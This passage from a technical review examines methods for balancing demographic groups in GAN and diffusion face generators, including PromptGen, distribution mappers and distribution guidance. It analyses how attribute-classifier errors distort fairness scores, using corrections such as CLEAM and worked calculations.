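$$\mathbb E_v\Big[-\log\Big|\det\frac{\partial M}{\partial v}\Big|-\log p(z)-\sum_a\beta_a\,\gamma_a(G(z))\Big],\qquad z=M(v)$$

The first term rewards spreading the codes out, the second keeps them where the original prior is dense, and the third favours the groups that need a larger share. Up to a constant, this is the KL divergence of the network's distribution from $q$. This direction heavily penalises codes that are very unlikely under $q$ but penalises leaving out part of $q$ much less, so the network may lose some variety.

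One experiment suggests that the network can fall well short of its target. Wu and colleagues first trained PromptGen to produce faces matching the text "a photo of a person without makeup", and 81.6% of the faces were women's. To balance gender, they then put a second network in front of the first, with the values of $\beta$ doubled, and the share of women fell to 49.3%. If the classifier was certain about most faces and the second network had matched its target, doubling $\beta$ would have reduced the share to about 18%.

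For pairs of binary attributes, they instead trained PromptGen to produce each combination separately and sampled equally from each. For age and gender, and for age and glasses, each combination's share typically differed from 25% by 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points. The figures published by Karakas and colleagues correspond to gaps of 4.4 to 5.7 points for their own method and 6.4 to 6.8 points for that of Tan and colleagues. For gender and glasses, the gap was within 1.5 points for all three methods. CelebA classifiers both guided PromptGen and labeled its output for these counts, so these results are circular in the same way as the earlier ones.

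Training PromptGen requires gradients through both the generator and the classifier. Once trained, PromptGen needs no classifier and takes 0.2 seconds per image. In a test with text prompts, a method that optimised each code for 50 steps took 21.5 seconds.

### Correcting for the classifier's errors

Gerych and colleagues' method needs no gradients. They draw random codes, generate the images and sort the codes by the group that the classifier predicts. Taking equal numbers from each predicted group gives a balanced set if the classifier is perfect. Otherwise, they take unequal numbers so that the classifier's errors cancel.

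Let $E_{ij}$ be the probability that an image belongs to group $i$ when the classifier predicts group $j$. If a fraction $\lambda_j$ of the codes comes from pile $j$, the true share of group $i$ is

$$s_i=\sum_j E_{ij}\lambda_j$$

Suppose there are two groups, and the classifier is right for 90% of the images it labels A and 80% of those it labels B. Equal numbers from the two piles would give a true share for A of $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.2=55\%$. The correct fraction satisfies

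$$0.9\lambda_A+0.2(1-\lambda_A)=0.5,\qquad \lambda_A=\frac{0.3}{0.7}\approx0.43$$

so 43% of the codes should come from predicted A and 57% from predicted B.

With two groups, this equation always has a solution between 0 and 1 if more than half of the predictions for each group are right. With more groups, exact balance is possible only if some mixture of the columns of $E$ has equal entries. In Gerych and colleagues' terms, the vector of ones must lie in the convex cone of those columns, which is the set of all their sums with non-negative weights.

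This condition can fail even with a fairly good classifier. Suppose the piles for three groups have the following true composition:

| Classifier's prediction | Truly A | Truly B | Truly C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| C | 40% | 10% | 50% |

At least 40% of the samples in each predicted class truly belong to A, so no mixture of the classes can bring A's share down to a third. The best option is to take no samples from predicted A and equal numbers from the other two, which gives a 40/30/30 split. When an equal split is impossible, Gerych and colleagues choose the weights that maximise the entropy of the true shares, which minimises their KL divergence from uniform.

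### Where the error rates come from

The error rates in $E$ depend on how common each group is in the generator's output. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of women and 95% of men, and the generator produces 90% women. Of every 1,000 faces, the classifier puts 95 men and 45 women in the "men" pile, so that pile is only 68% men. The "women" pile is 99.4% women. Drawing equal numbers of codes from the two piles would therefore give 34% men. An even split requires drawing 73% of the codes from the "men" pile.

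Developers usually publish error rates for each true group, so Gerych and colleagues convert them with Bayes' rule:

$$P(y=i\mid\hat y=j)=\frac{P(\hat y=j\mid y=i)\,P(y=i)}{P(\hat y=j)}$$

Here $y$ is the true group and $\hat y$ is the prediction. The denominator is the share of generated images that the classifier labels $j$, found by counting. The true shares $P(y=i)$ follow from the counts and the published error rates. In the example, the classifier labels 14% of the faces as men's, and solving $0.95m+0.05(1-m)=0.14$ gives the true share, $m=10\%$.

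This conversion assumes that the classifier makes the same errors on generated faces as on its test photographs. If it makes different errors on distorted or unusual generated faces, the calculated weights will be wrong.

Even correct weights can change the mix within a group. In the example, the classifier mistakes 5% of the women in the original output for men. In the corrected set, these misclassified women make up 47% of the women. If short hair causes the mistake, nearly half of the women now have short hair. No measure based only on group shares would detect this change, because gender is exactly balanced.

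Gerych and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect classifier can change the distribution within groups, and they leave correcting this to future work. Vérine and colleagues propose a fairness criterion that would be more likely to reveal such a change, because it compares each group's generated images with real images of the same group.

### Training the mapper

The sorted codes are a finite set. To generate more without running the classifier, Gerych and colleagues train a distribution mapper, a second, much smaller GAN that produces latent codes instead of images. It trains with the usual GAN objective, using the balanced set of codes in place of real images. The printed objective has a minus sign before its second term, presumably by mistake, because the sign would reward the discriminator for accepting the mapper's codes as real.

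Gerych and colleagues use CTGAN, a GAN designed for tabular data. Image GANs rely on relationships between neighbouring pixels, but the order of the numbers in a latent code is arbitrary. For the largest face GAN they tested, the mapper had two hidden layers of 512 units.

The mapper replaces many trial runs of the generator with a single pass through a small network. But the collected codes are already as balanced as the classifier allows, so the mapper cannot be expected to improve on that balance, and any errors in what it learns can make the balance worse.

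### Tests on shapes and ages

The first test used pictures of a single circle or square of random size, colour and position. The generator was a variational autoencoder that produced too few circles. A linear classifier labelled the codes, and a nearly perfect neural network counted the shapes in the output. Correcting for the linear classifier's errors brought the collected set much closer to an even split than using its labels uncorrected. The mapper trained on that set gave a more even split than any other method tested.

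The second test used a DCGAN trained on greyscale faces from UTKFace. Gerych and colleagues divided age into ten groups, mostly ten years wide, and sorted the codes with a reduced version of the classifier they later used to count the results. Again, the error correction helped and the mapper had the most even output, although it produced too few faces of people aged 10 to 19. MaGNET and polarity sampling produced more young faces than the unmodified GAN but few older ones.

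These two tests are more convincing than those that use the same classifier to guide the noise distribution and to count the samples in each group, because they use a better classifier for the counting. However, both tests are small, and Gerych and colleagues present the results only as bar charts without error bars.

The mapper also requires discrete groups, so continuous attributes such as age and skin tone must be divided into ranges. Ten-year age groups could be equal in size even if most people in their thirties were 31. Narrower groups would reduce this problem, but a classifier would confuse neighbouring groups more often, which could make exact balance impossible. Gerych and colleagues plan to extend the method to continuous attributes.

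### Race in a Progressive GAN

The third test compared how well the mapper and several other resampling methods balanced race in images from a ProGAN trained on CelebA-HQ. DeepFace, a face analysis package, assigned each image to one of six racial groups. The table shows the KL divergence of the group shares from uniform and the highest share of white faces possible at that divergence, which occurs when the other five groups are equally common.

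| Method | KL from uniform | Highest possible white share |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GAN | 0.68 | 69% |
| Latent editing | 0.62 | 67% |
| Tan and colleagues | 0.60 | 66% |
| Polarity sampling, common outputs | 0.57 | 65% |
| MaGNET | 0.56 | 64% |
| Polarity sampling, rare outputs | 0.49 | 61% |
| Distribution mapper | 0.41 | 57% |

The mapper reduced KL by 40%, the largest improvement in the test. But if the other five groups were equally common, the share of white faces fell only from about 69% to 57%, and the share of each other group rose from 6.1% to 8.7%. Equal representation would require 16.7% for every group.

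The comparison favours the mapper in one respect, because Gerych and colleagues used the same classifier, DeepFace, to select the mapper's training codes and to count each group in its output. They treated DeepFace as accurate and did not correct for its errors, so, as in model rebalancing, those errors can improve the mapper's score. MaGNET and polarity sampling do not have this advantage, because they select codes without a classifier.

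Some of the other methods also ran under poor conditions. Tan and colleagues fitted their mixtures in StyleGAN2's intermediate latent space, and ProGAN has no such space. The latent editing baseline moved each code in small steps and stopped as soon as a linear classifier assigned it to the intended group. Many edited codes would therefore lie just across the classifier's boundary, where the face may not have changed enough for DeepFace to assign it to the same group. Polarity sampling ran only at $\rho=2$ and $\rho=-2$, and another value might have given better balance.

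Another surprising result is that favouring common outputs improved racial balance almost as much as MaGNET did, when it should have made the imbalance worse if white faces are the common outputs. If Gerych and colleagues drew their pool of codes uniformly, as Humayun and colleagues do, instead of from the GAN's Gaussian prior, that change alone might have altered the racial shares. The paper reports no error bars, so the difference between 0.56 and 0.57 could also be due to chance. It doesn't report FID either, so any loss of image quality is unknown.

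### Why white faces remained over-represented

The codes collected for training were exactly balanced according to DeepFace's labels, so the remaining imbalance must have arisen in the mapper. Gerych and colleagues suggest that most regions of the latent space produce white faces. A mapper that only approximates its training codes will often miss the small region of a rare group and output codes from the surrounding region, which produces mostly white faces.

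A simple calculation shows how large the error was. Suppose a fraction $e$ of the mapper's codes behave like random draws from the original prior, while the rest are perfectly balanced. If the other five groups are equally common, the white share is

$$0.167(1-e)+0.693e$$

A value of 56.7% requires $e$ to be about 0.76, so the mapper's output was about as unbalanced as if three quarters of its codes had come from the original prior.

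The mapper's task is difficult because the groups may differ only slightly in latent space. A standard Gaussian code in 512 dimensions has a length of about 23. If one group's codes are shifted by 2 units in one direction, their distribution in the other 511 dimensions is still almost identical to that of other codes. The mapper's discriminator has to detect the shift before the mapper can learn it, and there may be few distinct examples of a rare group.

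One could combine the mapper with rejection, using the mapper to make rare groups more common and a classifier to remove the surplus. With the shares above, collecting 1,000 faces from each of the six groups would take about 11,500 draws instead of 16,300. The groups would also be exactly balanced by DeepFace's labels, but rejection would not undo any changes the mapper made within groups.

Gerych and colleagues also applied the mapper to a diffusion model, with age as the attribute.

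### Search, reference photographs and rejection in later work

Evolutionary search, which produces the data for model rebalancing, avoids the mapper's errors because a classifier checks every code. *Zero-shot demographically unbiased image generation from an existing biased StyleGAN* extends the search to combinations such as Black women. Finding a starting point takes little computation even for a rare combination. If 1.7% of the faces are Black and half of those are of women, it takes about 120 random draws on average.

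The resulting codes are balanced by construction, but they do not follow the original prior within each group. The search favours codes near its starting points, so the mix of ages or hairstyles may change. If the starting face is misclassified, the search may also collect many similar faces with the same wrong label. *Zero-shot racially balanced dataset generation using an existing biased StyleGAN2* argues that such errors should be rare, because the classifier would have to keep making the same mistake for the search to continue.

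In the same paper, Jain, Memon and Togelius tested whether the balanced faces help to train face recognition systems. They pre-trained three systems on four versions of the synthetic data, then trained them further on VGGFace2, a set of real photographs. One system, ElasticFace, became 5 to 7 percentage points more accurate for all four racial groups in the test after pre-training on one of the smaller synthetic sets. But the accuracy gap between its best and worst groups grew slightly, from 6.9 to 7.5 points. The gap narrowed in seven of the 12 combinations of system and synthetic set and widened in the other five.

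Much of the gain in accuracy may come from the additional training images rather than from their racial balance. The baseline systems trained only on real photographs, and no comparison used an equally large but unbalanced synthetic set.

*Fair Image Generation from Pre-trained Models by Probabilistic Modeling* uses a small balanced reference set to train a probabilistic circuit, a model built so that many of its probabilities can be calculated exactly. The circuit works with an existing generator. The method therefore needs similar data to fairTL when fairTL starts from a released GAN, but it doesn't change the generator's weights.

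Recent research on balancing a whole output distribution has moved towards diffusion models, as in *Debias Anything* (2026), but some researchers still balance StyleGAN2's output simply by selecting from the generated images. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026) uses fictitious people to test how fairly AI models can be made to forget information. The researchers generated over 450,000 faces, labelled their age, gender and ethnicity with a FairFace classifier, and used stratified sampling to select 4,000.

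This discards more than 99% of the images, but it requires no new network and leaves a large supply of rare faces. At the 0.26% share of Indian faces that Jain, Memon and Togelius found in StyleGAN2's output, 450,000 draws would contain about 1,170 Indian faces. A dataset of 4,000 people split equally among six ethnic groups would need only about 667 from each. For a dataset that researchers build once, this may be easier than training a mapper and checking what it has changed.

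## How classifier errors distort the reported gains

Researchers have usually assumed that an attribute classifier with about 97% accuracy is good enough for counting groups. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo and colleagues compared classifier counts with human labels. They argue that the errors they found are large enough to cast doubt on the improvements reported in earlier papers, including their own paper on fairTL.

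### Counting by hand

The comparison uses the earlier faces from the CelebA-HQ versions of StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin. Four crowd workers labelled each face by gender and by whether the hair was black, and the researchers used the majority label. Workers could also mark an image as unidentifiable. Excluding these images removed about 3% of the total and left about 9,000 per GAN. The researchers drew 30 batches of 400 images from each labelled set and ran four classifiers on them.

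By the workers' count, 64.2% of the StyleGAN2 faces were women's. The classifiers gave lower figures. The last column applies a correction explained below.

| Classifier | Accuracy on women | Accuracy on men | Measured share of women | Relative error | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 98.3% | 61.0% | 4.98% | 63.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.8% | 97.5% | 60.7% | 5.45% | 63.7% |
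| ResNet-34 | 93.2% | 97.6% | 59.6% | 7.17% | 63.4% |
| VGG-16 | 80.1% | 91.9% | 53.2% | 17.13% | 63.6% |

These errors are relative to the true share, so 4.98% means 3.2 percentage points and 17.13% means 11 points. All 16 errors across both GANs and both attributes fell within this range and made the GAN look more balanced than it was.

The true imbalance is an FD of 0.201, but ResNet-18 gives 0.156 and VGG-16 only 0.045. Switching from ResNet-18 to VGG-16 would lower the measured FD by 71% without any change to the GAN. Scores from papers that use different classifiers are therefore not comparable without correction.

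A classifier's average accuracy is a poor predictor of the size of the error. For black hair, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 both had an average accuracy of about 88%, yet their errors on StyleGAN2 were 6.84% and 11.98%. ResNet-34 was worse at recognising the larger group, so it wrongly assigned more images to the smaller one.

### Correcting the count

Let $p$ be the true share of women, and let $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ be the classifier's accuracies on women and men. The images that it labels as women's are the women it gets right and the men it gets wrong, so the measured share is on average

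$$\hat p = p\,\alpha_0+(1-p)(1-\alpha_1)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction, which Teo and colleagues call CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement):

$$p=\frac{\hat p-(1-\alpha_1)}{\alpha_0+\alpha_1-1}$$

For ResNet-18 on StyleGAN2, this is

$$p=\frac{0.610-0.017}{0.947+0.983-1}=\frac{0.593}{0.930}\approx0.638$$

which is close to the true 0.642. The same formula converts the ends of a confidence interval. The uncorrected interval of 0.602 to 0.618 misses the true share, while the corrected one, 0.629 to 0.646, contains it.

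For each combination of GAN and attribute, the correction reduced the average error from 8–10% to about 1% or less. It also worked on sets of real photographs where the true shares were known. When 90% of the faces belonged to one age group, the classifier's estimate was 69.0% and the corrected estimate was 90.5%.

However, the corrected intervals are too narrow. At a 95% confidence level, about 15 of the 16 intervals for the two GANs should contain the true share, but only 11 do. (None of the uncorrected intervals contains it.) One reason is that CLEAM treats the accuracies as exact, although they are estimated from a limited number of validation photographs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty in a similar correction by redrawing the accuracies at random in each of 10,000 simulated samples, which widens the interval. With 1,000 validation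 photographs of each gender, including this uncertainty would widen the interval for StyleGAN2 from about ±0.9 to ±1.3 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), which applies the formula to language models that grade answers, traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. It warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, because dividing by it magnifies any error in the measured share. The denominator is 0.93 for the gender classifier above but 0.60 for the age classifier in the test on photographs, so the age correction multiplies errors by 1.7.

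### Are the earlier gains smaller than the error?

Teo and colleagues credit the reweighting method of Choi and colleagues with a relative improvement of 2.35% in gender balance, and two successors, fairTL and an early method by Um and Suh, with further improvements of 0.32% and 0.75%. All three figures are below 4.98%, the smallest measurement error Teo and colleagues found, so they argue that the gains may not be reliable.

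Choi and colleagues themselves reported a 49.3% reduction in FD. The two percentages differ so much because they measure different things. In a supplement, Teo and colleagues convert each FD score back into a group share and calculate

$$\text{relative improvement}=\frac{|\hat p_{\text{old}}-\hat p_{\text{new}}|}{\hat p_{\text{old}}}$$

They work this out only for the 0.32% figure. With a 10% reference set, reweighting had an FD of 0.107 and fairTL had 0.105. Since the smaller group's share is $0.5-\mathrm{FD}/\sqrt2$, these scores correspond to shares of 42.43% and 42.57%, a relative change of about 0.3%.

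FD measures the distance from an even split, while this formula divides by the whole share. Near balance, one can remove half of the remaining imbalance and barely change the share. The table applies the formula to the smaller group after a 49.3% cut in FD, from three starting points:

| Share before | Share after | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 47.7% | 48.8% | 2.35% |
| 30.0% | 39.9% | 33% |
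| 13.6% | 31.5% | 132% |

The two published figures could therefore describe the same result only if the uncorrected GAN was already almost balanced. This is unlikely, because the pooled training data in the 90/10 setting contained between 13.6% and 30% men, depending on the size of the reference set. The 2.35% may come from a single pair of scores, but the supplement does not identify the pair.

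The example for fairTL is also the least favourable one available. The same formula gives very different results for other scores that Teo et al. published for gender:

| Comparison with reweighting | FD | Smaller group's share | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| fairTL, 10% reference set | 0.107 → 0.105 | 42.4% → 42.6% | 0.3% |
| fairTL++, 10% | 0.107 → 0.062 | 42.4% → 45.6% | 7.5% |
| fairTL, 2.5% | 0.246 → 0.130 | 32.6% → 40.8% | 25% |
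| fairTL++, 2.5% | 0.246 → 0.092 | 32.6% → 43.5% | 33% |

A more basic problem with the charge is that it compares an error in one measurement with a difference between two. If the same classifier counts the output of both GANs and makes errors at the same rates, then

$$\hat p_{\text{new}}-\hat p_{\text{old}}=(\alpha_0+\alpha_1-1)(p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}})$$

The factor in front is below 1 for any imperfect classifier, so constant error rates can shrink a real change but not create one, as in the earlier comparison of real and generated images.

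Teo and colleagues' rerun of reweighting supports this. Using the published code, they trained one BigGAN with importance weights and one without. The measured share of women fell from 72.7% to 68.0%, and the corrected share fell from 73.8% to 69.0%. The corrected intervals, 73.3–74.4% and 68.6–69.3%, are far apart. FD falls by 20.7% before the correction and by 20.2% after it, so the classifier's errors hardly affect the estimated gain. Teo and colleagues conclude that reweighting is effective, but they trained only one GAN of each kind, so the intervals leave out the variation between training runs.

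For hair colour, the correction changes the size of the imbalance much more. The larger group's share fell from 72.9% to 71.6% as measured, and from 80.3% to 78.5% after correction. The gain is again real but small, and the remaining imbalance is worse than measured.

### The score of a perfectly balanced generator

Classifier errors are more of a problem for claims that a GAN has become almost perfectly balanced. Teo and colleagues do not calculate what score such a GAN would get, but it follows from their model. Substituting the measured share into FD, with an even split as the target, gives

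$$\mathrm{FD}=\sqrt2\,\left|(\alpha_0+\alpha_1-1)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac{\alpha_0-\alpha_1}{2}\right|$$

At $p=\tfrac12$ the first term vanishes, which leaves $|\alpha_0-\alpha_1|/\sqrt2$. With accuracies of 0.947 and 0.983, a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.025. This FD floor depends on the difference between the two accuracies, so it varies widely among the classifiers in the paper:

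| Classifier and dataset | Accuracies | FD of a balanced generator |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, ResNet-18, CelebA | 97.6%, 97.9% | 0.002 |
| Gender, ResNet-18, CelebA-HQ | 94.7%, 98.3% | 0.025 |
| Smiling, ResNet-18, CelebA-HQ | 93.3%, 87.7% | 0.040 |
| Age, ResNet-18, CelebA | 74.9%, 85.2% | 0.073 |
| Gender, VGG-16, CelebA-HQ | 80.1%, 91.9% | 0.083 |

The experiment with real photographs confirms the effect. When exactly half of the faces belonged to each age group, the classifier measured one group's share as 45.0%, which gives an FD of 0.071.

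A generator can score below the floor only if it is slightly unbalanced in the direction that offsets the classifier's errors. An FD of 0 means that 51.9% of the faces are women's with the CelebA-HQ gender classifier, and 58.2% with VGG-16. These errors can also reverse a ranking. With the CelebA-HQ classifier, a GAN that produces 52% women would score 0.001, better than the 0.025 of a perfectly balanced one.

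FairTL++ has four published scores below 0.025. The two lowest are 0.010 for gender on CelebA and 0.003 for race on UTKFace. Neither establishes near-perfect balance, because Teo et al. give no separate accuracies for the groups. The gender score may well be right, since the CelebA classifier in the table has a floor of only 0.002. The race score is harder to trust, because a difference of 0.4 points between the accuracies on white and non-white faces would give a balanced generator an FD of 0.003. Even with a perfect classifier, chance alone would give a balanced generator an average score of about 0.006 in a sample of 10,000 images.

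Choi and colleagues' general definition of FD removes most of the floor that classifier errors create, because the same classifier is also applied to the reference set. If it labels 48.2% of a balanced reference set as women, a generator scores 0 when 48.2% of its images are labeled as women. If the classifier's error rates are constant, FD is too small by the same factor for every generator, so percentage reductions in FD are correct.

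### Errors on generated faces

All of this assumes that the classifier is as accurate on generated faces as on real photographs. Teo and colleagues could test this with their hand-labelled images, and the accuracies differed by less than two percentage points. But even differences this small can matter when a GAN is nearly balanced. ResNet-18's accuracies on women and men were 94.0% and 98.4% for StyleGAN2's faces, and 95.7% and 96.6% for StyleSwin's. With these accuracies, StyleGAN2 would score 0.031 and StyleSwin 0.006 even if both were perfectly balanced.

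The classifier alone can thus produce a difference in FD of about 0.025 between two generators. Several published differences are smaller. For example, FD fell from 0.075 to 0.057 when fairTL++ balanced black hair in StyleGAN2. In Um and Suh's experiments, the LeCam divergence gave an FD of 0.039, compared with 0.047 for the Wasserstein distance.

The drop from 0.246 to 0.092 with the smallest CelebA reference set is far too large for classifier errors to explain. If the true shares had not changed, the classifier would have had to mislabel an additional 16% of the women in fairTL++'s output as men.

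However, Teo and colleagues measured these accuracies on high-quality GANs, after removing faces that workers could not identify. A GAN trained on a few thousand balanced photographs may render the smaller group badly, which could lead the classifier to make more mistakes. Choi and colleagues warn that their classifiers, although highly accurate on real photographs, may have "blind spots" on generated ones, and they suggest human evaluation as future work.

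Researchers could check this without labelling every image. The study of language-model judges describes a second estimator, PPI++, which uses human labels for a small sample of the tested model's output. Its simplest form takes the classifier's share for the full output and adds the difference between the human and classifier shares in the small sample. Suppose people label 48% of 500 images from a debiased GAN as men, while the classifier labels 46% of the same 500 and 45% of 10,000 as men. The estimate is then $0.45+(0.48-0.46)=47\%$. If the classifier is wrong about 5% of the images, the margin of error is about ±2 points, compared with ±4.4 for the 500 human labels alone.

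Images with no clear group cause a different error. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) hand-labelled 6,000 images from three text-to-image diffusion models. In 12.48% of them, the annotators could not determine the person's gender because the picture showed several people, someone from behind, or no face at all. A classifier that must choose a gender will label these images anyway. If it splits them evenly and 80% of the other images show men, the measured share of men falls to about 76%.

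Discarding doubtful images can distort a bias estimate more than keeping them. One of the seven tools that Lyu and colleagues tested ignored every image for which CLIP was less than 90% confident. It discarded 80.9% of the clear images and overestimated one model's bias by 26.95%. Small samples may explain part of the overestimate. The bias score is the absolute difference between the numbers of men and women, as a fraction of the total, averaged over many prompts with 20 images each. A perfectly balanced model would score about 0.18 by chance with 20 usable images per prompt, but about 0.38 with four. Their own tool, which removes unsuitable images with face detection before applying CLIP, differed from the human result by 0.47% to 1.23%.

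*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tests classifiers without human labels. It uses prompts that specify the group, such as "a group of three Black women", and counts a classifier as correct when it agrees with the prompt. On 1,832 faces, FairFace and CLIP were correct about race 95% to 96% of the time and about gender over 99% of the time. DeepFace, which Gerych and colleagues used to count races without correcting for its errors, was correct 88% of the time for race and 93% for gender. Faces generated from such explicit prompts may be unusually easy to classify, so accuracy on ordinary output could be lower.

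### More than two groups, and labels that people dispute

CLEAM's experiments cover only attributes with two values. Teo and colleagues show how to extend the formula to more groups by solving one equation for each:

$$\hat p_i=\sum_j \alpha_{i\mid j}\,p_j$$

where $\alpha_{i\mid j}$ is the probability that the classifier assigns a member of group $j$ to group $i$. Two groups require two error rates, but six racial groups require 30, and the rarest groups supply the fewest validation images for estimating them.

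Rare groups are hard to measure even with two categories. Suppose a classifier labels 1.8% of the faces as Black, about the share that Tan and colleagues measured in StyleGAN2's output. If it mislabels 1.7% of the other faces as Black, the share after correcting for this error is only about 0.1%. If it mislabels 2%, the corrected share is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such results to zero, which avoids an impossible answer but does not make the estimate precise.

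The correction also needs a true label for every validation image, but people often disagree about which race label is correct. In *EquiSteer* (2026), two annotators labelled 600 generated images by gender, race or eyeglasses. They disagreed with each other about race roughly as often as either disagreed with GPT-4o, the best automatic labeller tested. The corrected shares could therefore depend on which annotator's labels are used.

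Teo and colleagues chose gender and black hair partly because they are less ambiguous than many other attributes. But they acknowledge that age lies on a spectrum, that labellers bring their own cultural assumptions, and that judging gender by facial features can misclassify people who do not fit traditional expectations. CLEAM corrects for a classifier's errors as measured against its validation labels, so if the people who made those labels shared a bias, the correction would reproduce it.

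The choice of categories can matter more than classifier error. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) merges FairFace's seven racial categories into four: Black, Indian, East and Southeast Asian together, and white, Middle Eastern and Latino together. A generator that produced the seven original groups in equal shares would have an FD of 0 before the merger. With the same images, the four merged groups would have shares of 14%, 14%, 29% and 43%, and the FD would be 0.237.

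Rules for unrecognised faces can also change the result. *BiasIG* (2026) labels images with a model trained on FairFace, tries again when the model cannot recognise a person, and discards the image if it keeps failing. This keeps arbitrary labels out of the count, but it distorts the measured proportions unless failures are equally common in every group. For example, if discarding removed 20% of the men and 5% of the women from a balanced set, 46% of the remaining images would show men, and the FD would be 0.061.

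Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, argue that fairness results for generative models are rarely comparable across papers, and propose that researchers publish a "Fairness Card" stating their prompts, their metrics and how they treat refusals. For GANs, the card would also need to list the group categories, the number of discarded images and the classifier's accuracy on each group, because readers need all three to correct a published FD score.

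## Guiding an unconditional diffusion model while it samples

Like a face GAN, an unconditional diffusion model generates faces without a text prompt. Researchers have also trained both on the same photographs, so the diffusion model is the closest available comparison for GAN resampling. Resampling a GAN's prior can only influence the starting point, but guidance can adjust a diffusion model's image at every sampling step.

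### Adding an attribute signal at each step

At each step, the network takes a noisy image $x_t$ and estimates the score, the direction in which $x_t$ would have to change to look more like a typical noisy photograph. The score also gives a rough estimate of the finished image, $\hat x_0(x_t)$, which is the average of all the images that $x_t$ could still become. Guidance runs an attribute classifier on this estimate, computes the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to $x_t$, and adds it to the score. The sampler then takes its usual step.

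Razafindralambo, Precioso and colleagues (2026), in *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance*, derive the gradient for any set of target shares. If group $a$ has the share $p_a$ in the original output and should have $\bar p_a$, the guided score is

$$\nabla\log p_t(x_t)+\lambda\,\nabla_{x_t}\log\sum_a\frac{\bar p_a}{p_a}\,P\big(a\mid\hat x_0(x_t)\big)$$

The ratio $\bar p_a/p_a$ is the importance weight used in reweighting, which is 5 for men and 0.556 for women in the 90/10 case. At $\lambda=1$, the formula has the same target distribution as exact rejection, so a perfect sampler would produce that distribution without discarding any images.

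Real samplers fall short of this because the preview is unreliable early on. If 10% of the images that $x_t$ could become show men, their average still looks like a woman, and the classifier may be almost certain that it shows one. Razafindralambo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their sampling approximate. They also apply the formula to combinations of attributes and use it to remove the association between "male" and "young" in a model trained on CelebA-HQ.

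Setting $\lambda$ above 1 strengthens the correction but reduces variety. According to *What does guidance do?* (2024), guided sampling does not produce the intended distribution, and the variety of its output approaches zero as the strength increases. Guidance used for other purposes can also unbalance a model's output. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) separates this imbalance into a part from the model and a part from the guidance, and the part from the guidance can remain after debiasing. Truncation can similarly undo a correction to a GAN's prior.

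### Steering a whole batch towards target shares

To balance gender, Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, set a target for the whole batch of images without specifying which faces should change. They use this method, distribution guidance, because they found that guiding a random half of the images towards "man" distorts faces that already look clearly female, while faces near the classifier's boundary change easily.

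It also avoids the unreliable preview by reading the attribute from the network's internal features. The network's encoder compresses the noisy image into features $h$, and its decoder turns them into a noise prediction. Parihar and colleagues run the sampler backwards on 2,000 labelled photographs per attribute to recover the features at each step. They then train one linear classifier per step to predict the attribute from these features, which takes about eight minutes in total.

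During sampling, the classifier $g$ gives each of the $N$ images in a batch a probability for each group. The average of these probabilities, $\hat p$, estimates the batch's group shares, and the method changes every image's features to bring that average closer to the target:

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N g(h_i,t),\qquad \tilde h_i=h_i-\gamma\,\nabla_{h_i}\mathcal L(\hat p,\bar p)$$

The loss $\mathcal L$ is the chi-square distance, and $\gamma$ is the guidance strength, which Parihar and colleagues set to 1,500. The decoder then predicts the noise from the changed features $\tilde h_i$.

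The gradient explains why mainly the faces near the boundary change. With two groups and an even target, the usual chi-square distance is $4(\hat p-\tfrac12)^2$, where $\hat p$ is now the estimated share of men. If image $i$ has the probability $p_i$ of showing a man, and $s_i$ is the linear score behind that probability, then

$$\nabla_{h_i}\mathcal L=\frac{8}{N}\Big(\hat p-\frac12\Big)\,p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla_{h_i}s_i$$

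The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 for an ambiguous face and 0.0099 for one the classifier is 99% sure about, so the ambiguous face gets a push about 25 times as strong. The push disappears once the average reaches one half.

This has two drawbacks. A batch of 100 androgynous faces, each with a 50% probability of being male, would meet the target as well as 50 men and 50 women. And if the guidance turns the most masculine-looking women into men, it changes the mix within both groups. Rejecting samples would preserve that mix.

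The method also needs a reasonably large batch. FD for gender was 0.108 with two images per batch, 0.046 with 100, and 0.058 with 200.

### Results on CelebA-HQ, and a rerun

Parihar and colleagues generated 10,000 faces per attribute with a diffusion model trained on CelebA-HQ. "Race" here means a binary split into Black and white. Each cell gives FD and then FID against a balanced set of photographs:

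| Method | Gender | Race | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.178 / 54.6 | 0.334 / 60.0 | 0.251 / 75.2 |
| Classifier on the preview | 0.127 / 48.9 | 0.326 / 58.5 | 0.051 / 78.6 |
| Fixed edit to the features | 0.001 / 37.4 | 0.214 / 42.7 | 0.330 / 75.0 |
| Group chosen for each image | 0.113 / 51.5 | 0.184 / 56.5 | 0.118 / 57.6 |
| Distribution guidance | 0.049 / 50.3 | 0.113 / 52.4 | 0.014 / 51.8 |

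Distribution guidance had the best balance for race and eyeglasses. For gender, a fixed edit to the features did better on both measures, but Parihar and colleagues report that it produced visible artefacts and faces that looked alike. If so, FID did not reflect these flaws, which makes it weaker evidence for the other methods too. Guidance with a classifier on the preview was also seven times slower.

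The scores for eyeglasses are hard to believe. If FD came from hard labels, a score of 0.251 would mean 32% of the unguided faces had glasses, but only 1,468 of the 30,000 training photographs (about 5%) show them. FD here uses average probabilities, but to produce that score the classifier would still have to give faces without glasses about a 30% probability of having them.

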